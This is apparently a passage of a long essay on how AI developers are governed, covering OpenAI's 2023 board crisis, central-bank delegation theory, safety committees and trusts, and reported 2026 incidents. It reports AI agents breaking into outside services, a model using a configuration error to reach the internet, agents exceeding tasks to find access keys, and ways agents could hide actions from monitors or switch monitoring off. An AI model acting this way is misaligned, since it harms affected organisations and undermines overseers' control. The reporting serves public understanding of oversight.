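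The 97 percent figure doesn't measure confidence in Altman, because employees could have signed the letter for different reasons. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Others were presumably loyal to him, or angry at directors who had thrown their company into chaos without saying why.

When executives warned the directors that OpenAI might collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe need not preserve a company that undermines that goal. But if the directors had held firm, the staff would have gone to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had authority over them, and the directors would probably have lost what control they had over the technology.

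The board also weakened its own position by giving Microsoft almost no notice, having no successor who wanted the job on its terms, and never showing employees its evidence. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive the week. The board had a reason for its secrecy, though. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had kept his complaints from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

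In November 2023, OpenAI's board was trying to remove the chief executive, not to block a product. It would have asked much less of staff and investors if it had only wanted to delay one model and had explained why. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a successful chief executive is hard to remove, but weaker evidence about whether a board can enforce a limit.

### What the directors were not told

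A board can't act on problems it doesn't know about. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review products before release. The journalist Keach Hagey, in her book *The Optimist* (2025), describes three occasions on which that review seems to have failed:

- In late 2022 Altman told directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one.
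- Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Altman didn't mention it, and a director heard about it from an employee after a long board meeting.
- In 2023 Altman told Murati that, according to OpenAI's top lawyer, GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the review. She asked the lawyer, who was puzzled about where Altman had got that impression.

Microsoft ran the test in India, so the failure was not OpenAI's alone. The directors mainly complained that they had to discover such things by accident.

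Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused it and Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reports. Toner told jurors there was no single cause for Altman's firing and described "a pattern of behavior," according to Newsday. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

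Altman rejected this account. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI also relies on the investigation that Altman accepted as a condition of his return. WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted it, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." According to OpenAI's summary, the board dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

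That summary conflicts less with the directors' accounts than it seems to, because a director who thinks she is getting false information about safety reviews has lost trust in the chief executive, whether or not she thinks any particular product is dangerous. The law firm published no written report, so outsiders can't see how it dealt with the three episodes.

The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board, because the jury decided on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. Musk also owns a rival AI company and had a strong motive to present Altman as a liar. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary. If so, OpenAI's leaders had accepted the need for the money that gave outsiders so much power over the board.

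### Rogoff's strict central banker

Economists have studied a similar problem in governments that promise low inflation. Once workers have agreed on their wages, a government can create a little unexpected inflation, which makes labor cheaper, so companies hire more people. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

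Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Workers know she won't give in to the temptation, so they stop demanding the higher wages. In a simplified version of the model,

average inflation = k / b

share of a shock that reaches employment = b / (1 + b)

k is how far the government wants to push employment above its normal level, and b is the weight the banker puts on inflation relative to employment. In the table, k is 4 percentage points, and an unexpected shock would reduce employment by 5 percent if the banker did nothing.

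| | Banker who shares the government's weight (b = 1) | Stricter banker (b = 4) | Banker who cares only about inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Fall in employment after the shock | 2.5% | 4% | 5% |

A central banker who is stricter about inflation than society is delivers lower inflation but does less to protect jobs in an emergency. Rogoff showed that the ideal central banker therefore gives inflation more weight than society does, but not infinite weight.

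By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety committee should be stricter than the chief executive, but not so strict that it stops everything. In the earlier example about Anthropic's pledge, releasing a dangerous model would cost the company an expected $200 million and pausing would cost $1 billion, so its managers would release the model. A committee that gave the harm more than five times the weight the company did would pause. If it gave harm a thousand times the weight, it would also hold back a model expected to cause only $2 million of damage, and the company would lose $1 billion to prevent it.

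Rogoff's argument works only if the government can't replace the banker as soon as she displeases it. When inflation would be most useful, the government will want her to give way. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil," which the government will overrule whenever their interests really conflict. He replies that even a revocable appointment helps if revoking it takes time. A legislature has to hold hearings and debates, and some of its members will want to stall.

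Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* studies the case in between, where the government can dismiss the banker but only at a cost. The banker then follows her own judgment in ordinary times and does what the government wants when a shock is extreme. In the AI example, managers gain $800 million by releasing the model instead of pausing. If removing the committee would cost them $500 million in lawsuits and resignations, they will remove it, and a committee that foresees this will approve the release. The committee can still block a release that would gain managers less than $500 million. Lohmann considered this flexibility an advantage, because an extreme shock may be a good reason to suspend a rule. For an AI developer, it means the committee has the least power over the most profitable models.

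Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because something still has to stop the government from breaking its arrangement with the bank. An AI company that appoints its own safety committee has the same problem, so somebody outside the company has to make the committee hard to remove.

OpenAI's directors in 2023 seemed to meet Rogoff's condition, since no shareholder could dismiss them. But the staff and Microsoft forced most of them out after nearly all employees threatened to quit and Microsoft offered to hire them.

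### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. Both attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

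Most of the conditions about safety concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models," even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which is stronger than the informal authority that safety teams usually have. On these matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors may balance the mission against those interests.

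The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. The first chair under these terms is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all the corporation's board and committee meetings, and the corporation must give him whatever it gives its directors. Those rights would not have helped in 2022, when the directors themselves didn't hear about the test in India. The nonprofit can also ask for the access it reasonably needs to models, research and employees, and its own board makes the final decision if the corporation disagrees. A determined committee could use this right to look for problems that nobody had reported.

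The committee's powers are better protected than its members' seats. The nonprofit's board appoints its members, and nothing in the published terms prevents the board from replacing them. California must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't mention a change of chair. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware must receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," which may or may not include a change of chair.

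Most of the people who would replace a strict chair also oversee the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that the boards of the nonprofit and the business had the same members apart from Kolter. The restructuring terms required one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Dual directors must take yearly training on their separate duties, but they may still find it hard to set aside the business's revenue plans when they act for the nonprofit.

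The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth. It received 26 percent of the corporation, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years (OpenAI's *Our structure*). Those figures imply a valuation of $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee toward speed. Rogoff wanted a guardian who cared less about the short-term temptation than the person appointing her. The money would go to charity rather than to the directors, which weakens the temptation but does not remove it.

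Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, but shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If votes are proportional to ownership and the nonprofit opposes a dismissal, it would need the support of about 90 percent of the remaining shares. That would be hard to assemble in an ordinary dispute, but in November 2023 more than 90 percent of the staff took the same side within days.

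Two state governments now have an interest in the outcome, an advantage the 2023 board lacked. Neither party can end California's memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the corporation's mission or in the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain adds that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. These terms make the committee harder to override, as Lohmann's argument requires. But they would not have helped much against the staff letter, because an attorney general can't order engineers to keep working at OpenAI.

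Taylor (2025) maintains in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control." The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control is "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board tried to and failed, which does little to rebut him. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to say. OpenAI has since withheld at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have done so without the committee forcing it to.

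### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, owns a special class of Anthropic shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

A majority of Anthropic's board can replace the chief executive, so the Trust could eventually stop almost anything by choosing directors willing to stop it. The Trust can't order a director to vote a particular way, and it has a direct say over releases only in special cases, such as when a risk report relies on what competitors are doing. Anthropic must notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but otherwise the trustees depend largely on what its executives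 and directors tell them.

A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers or abolish it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls these rules "failsafe" provisions. They have a legitimate purpose, because without them nobody else could remove a self-selecting group of trustees that went wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

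The site's author later obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calls finding nothing bad in it "a small positive update" but says the earlier concerns still stand. Longterm Wiki, which uses an AI model to check its entries, reports in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that until November 2025, one way to change the Trust required 75 percent of a defined set of votes, and another required majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. Anthropic has said the required majorities increase as the Trust gains power.

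Under a 75 percent rule, anyone with just over a quarter of the votes can protect the Trust. Non-voting shares were not counted, so an investor could own a lot of Anthropic and have little influence over the result. The founders' attitude would matter a great deal. They are likely to defend the Trust while it agrees with them, but if it wanted to replace them or withhold their best model, they and the investors might be on the same side, as Altman and Microsoft were.

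The Trust is not publicly known to have stopped anything. The board had to consult it before dropping the pledge to pause, but it is not public whether any trustee objected.

| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Existing directors | The nonprofit's board | Existing trustees |
| Who can dismiss it | A majority of directors; in practice, staff and Microsoft together | The nonprofit's board | A large majority of stockholders can change or abolish it |
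| What it can stop | Anything the company does | Release of a model | Little directly; it elects most directors |
| What it sees | What executives told it | Whatever the corporation's directors see, and more on request | Notice of major changes, and what the company tells it |
| What it has stopped | Altman's employment, for five days | Nothing publicly known | Nothing publicly known |

### How problems reach these bodies

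OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test because an employee happened to speak to one of them. A body that oversees executives needs a way to hear from staff without going through those executives, and staff need to know they won't lose their jobs for using it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he sent directors a memo about weak security and received a warning from human resources. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says it fired him for leaking information and that his concerns played no part. Whichever account is true, a colleague who heard only his would have learned to be careful about writing to the board.

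In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. The next month current and former employees of several AI companies called for an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts.

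California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on the most serious risks, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter. Developers may not punish these employees for telling their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

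A quarterly report can arrive too late for a fast-moving problem such as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company released and withdrew within a week. Quarterly reports are better suited to slower problems, such as weak security or a safety test that a company repeatedly skips. Directors can also learn from the reports that executives have been misinforming them, provided that those executives don't edit the reports first.

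Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They may report directly to a regulator. In the United States, federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gain that protection when its shares are listed, but it would cover someone who reported a dangerous model only if the company had also misled investors about it.

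The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from particular causes, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law probably would not have helped the OpenAI staff who thought GPT-4o flattered its users too much, or the Meta employees who objected to romantic chatbots for teenagers.

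## OpenAI in 2026: ignored warnings, paused training and a withheld model

California's law covers models that escape their developer's control, and OpenAI had a problem of that kind in 2026. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its models closely enough, but the executives prioritized the release schedule. After the danger became real, OpenAI twice paused some of its training, restricted certain functions of its best model, and withheld that model's successor.

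### What the employees warned about

The fullest account of the warnings is in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report of September 29. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the newspaper's summary, independent researchers also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed, and the company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

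In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other, unnamed services.

The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21. They estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

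OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, based on tests it ran afterward. If so, OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the products it sold than on its own experiments.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a test that used $10 million of such computing would now cost about $12 million. Executives could foresee that expense and the delay, while a break-in was only a possibility. The estimate is only a rough guide to what the employees' requests would have cost, since the new system goes well beyond the old one and the exact requests aren't public. Nobody can say whether granting them would have stopped the agents.

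### The August pause

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Critical is the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, and it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

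Eleven days later OpenAI described a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs and work on customer-facing products continued. The large run restarted on August 28. Customers kept everything they already had, so the pause affected only future products.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules may matter more than the two weeks did. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble inside a model and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which study the model's actions and written reasoning. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

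The two employees had needed to persuade executives to slow a test down. Under the new rule, staff on call should stop a test unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. This is a large shift in the burden of proof, but the executives who wrote the rule can still change it.

### Astra goes on sale with restrictions

On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its framework allowed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

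At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend access, through a program called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. It trained the model to refuse such requests from everyone else. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other checks had to deal with the requests Astra did not refuse.

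Some of the safeguards inconvenienced paying customers, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying only to maximize first-week usage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before Astra continued, while tasks running through OpenAI's API would stop instead. OpenAI also left Astra off by default for enterprise customers, whose administrators had to turn it on.

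OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. The newly released Astra was more dangerous than its predecessor, but InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI replied, in effect, that Astra needed less watching because it behaved better. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, gives 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and again zero for Astra. Either difference is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and models have become better at recognizing tests.

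In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which like Astra meets the threshold for a Critical rating, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra costs a tenth as much per token (a chunk of text) as Astra, and OpenAI suggested using it to copy invoices into accounting software. OpenAI kept the protections built for Astra. In practice, the Critical rating has limited what customers can do with a model more than whether OpenAI will sell it.

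### A second pause and a withheld successor

OpenAI had to pause training again less than a month after it restarted its largest training run, and this pause was broader than the one in August. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools.

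The company was also dealing with incidents on US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that AI agents collecting data there exceeded their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and blocked internet access from the training environment. It resumed training 11 days after the pause began, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

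OpenAI says it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet while evading its monitors. But the August repairs had left gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, as part of a review of its models' activity since July.

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. At the start of that month, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope.

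The same week, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs about a fifth as much per token as Astra. In late October, OpenAI still recommended Sol and the original Astra for the most complex coding, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra was not yet on sale.

### What holding back cost

OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the two pauses cost. In August it said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," without giving a figure. The cost of the pauses depends on how much they delayed later products. If each pause delayed the next model by its own length, 25 days in all, and that model would have added 5 percent to annual revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI would have lost about $170 million, less than 2 percent of its reported third-quarter revenue.

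Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could cost more because the delay has no announced end. On the same assumptions, each month of waiting costs about $208 million, or less if customers who wanted the new model buy GPT-6.1 Sol instead. The table shows how much those purchases would reduce the cost of a three-month delay. It also shows how likely a serious incident would have to be for the delay to make financial sense, assuming the incident would cost $5 billion and three months of work would remove the risk.

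| Share of the extra revenue that Sol brings in anyway | Cost of waiting three months | Waiting pays if the chance of an incident is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $625 million | 12.5% |
| Half | $313 million | 6.3% |
| Four-fifths | $125 million | 2.5% |

The 5 percent and the $5 billion are invented, and lost revenue overstates lost profit because serving a model costs money. But the table shows why a cheaper model lowers the cost of caution. If OpenAI has a good substitute, it should wait even if it thinks an incident is quite unlikely.

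OpenAI's disappointing sales at the end of the year suggest a generous upper limit on the cost of withholding the model. Its annualized revenue in late November reportedly fell short of its own outlook by the equivalent of about $1 billion a month. Withholding the model may not have caused all of that shortfall, because OpenAI had also been cutting prices and its outlook may have been too optimistic.

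Competitors didn't wait for OpenAI. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged in early September that OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. OpenAI's revenue still reportedly rose by nearly half in the third quarter, which included the whole August pause and most of the September one. This suggests that a company can pause alone for a week or two, but it is little evidence of whether one could pause for six months.

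### Anthropic's pause

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

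Anthropic said on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. That pause lasted longer than OpenAI's August pause on models meant for release but covered only those environments. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, so this supports its claim that it would still stop voluntarily. It doesn't show whether the company would accept a pause that delayed an important product.

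### What outside evaluators could see

Most of what is known about the two companies' pauses comes from their own statements. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. OpenAI had already tried a small version of this that summer, and Anthropic announced a larger one on October 15.

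| | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR and one from Redwood Research | Six from METR |
| Timing | July 21 to August 11 | Announced October 15 |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see |
| Conditions | An escort on site and devices that never left the premises | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
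| Publication | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose what OpenAI redacted | METR's own findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |

The pilot was useful to OpenAI. The evaluators found that AI agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and that two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. They also found that OpenAI's coding agents could, in principle, bypass safety restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

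The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only the summary. They said they expected more openness in future reviews.

Anthropic gives METR much more freedom. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Other evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers, whose evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval.

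Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can examine this material and report their conclusions. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR works at Anthropic's invitation and can't stop a release, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, who work for an authority that can order it to change. METR's influence comes from what it can publish, so a company that doesn't mind bad publicity could ignore it.

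Excluding model architecture could matter a great deal, because a design that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down would make chain-of-thought monitoring less effective. Evaluators might be able to measure that effect, but they couldn't examine the design itself. Anthropic withholds such details because it thinks they are especially likely to leak.

OpenAI staff were arguing over the same issue. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes how three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, raised concerns about designs that would be harder to understand or control. Balesni proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't see, and he says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had complained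 that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI fired all three researchers on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, since police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

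Whatever the reason for the firings, they could weaken outside reviews. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He wants companies to set clear rules for such conversations. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, except on the excluded subjects.

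### Why OpenAI became more cautious

OpenAI presents its safety framework as a guide that worked. The best evidence is that on August 7 it restricted work on Astra before confirming that the model was Critical. The framework also shaped the limits on Astra's cyber functions. But OpenAI already had the framework when executives rejected the employees' warnings, and the framework hadn't led the company to monitor every test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 18. The company didn't mention its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, in any of its three main statements between August 7 and September 1.

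The break-in explains the timing better. Before July, poor monitoring exposed OpenAI to a harm that might never happen. Afterward, the company had victims who might sue and politicians asking questions. A headline in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* refers to Republican attorneys general warning Altman to preserve records. A second incident would have looked much worse, especially if it was caused by a model OpenAI had already sold to customers.

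The executives may also have changed their minds because the July incident showed that the employees' concern was realistic. Somebody who cared only about safety would have become more cautious too, so either motive would have led OpenAI to pause. A source told Axios that the incident began a broader change in how AI companies think about developing more powerful models safely.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the model was known to have harmed anyone. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company had promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch. Withholding Astra is the closest it is publicly known to have come to keeping that promise. But OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Sol ready to sell and the original Astra was still available, which made waiting much easier than it would have been with nothing new to offer.

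These explanations are compatible, but the change in incentives after July was probably the main reason OpenAI became more cautious, while Sol made it easier to withhold one particular model. The original Astra is a better test of what OpenAI would give up, because it had no similarly capable substitute. OpenAI sold Astra after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks.

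## Anthropic's limits on military use and the dispute with the Pentagon

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and which model to withhold. In the same year, a paying customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic continued to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

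### How a limit reaches a model on classified networks

Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling in the company's lawsuit against the government (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The military uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic has supplied through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic has much less control over these models. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but the company can't see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor can't change what the model does. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. It can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before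 approving.

The two limits therefore existed only in the contract. If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably not find out unless somebody told it. The contract could still restrain the department if its lawyers read it, but Anthropic couldn't tighten a filter as it can for an ordinary customer.

Training can enforce a limit without anyone monitoring the customer, but it is imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the model's use to suit the agency's work. The government later cited this episode as a reason to distrust the company.

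### From contract to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

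In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

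Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that might no longer apply as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* quotes his warning that AI could turn commercially available data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life." Agencies can lawfully buy much of that data, so a clause allowing any lawful use would not address his concern.

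Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and its product as essential in the other.

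Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here."

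### Two courts, two answers

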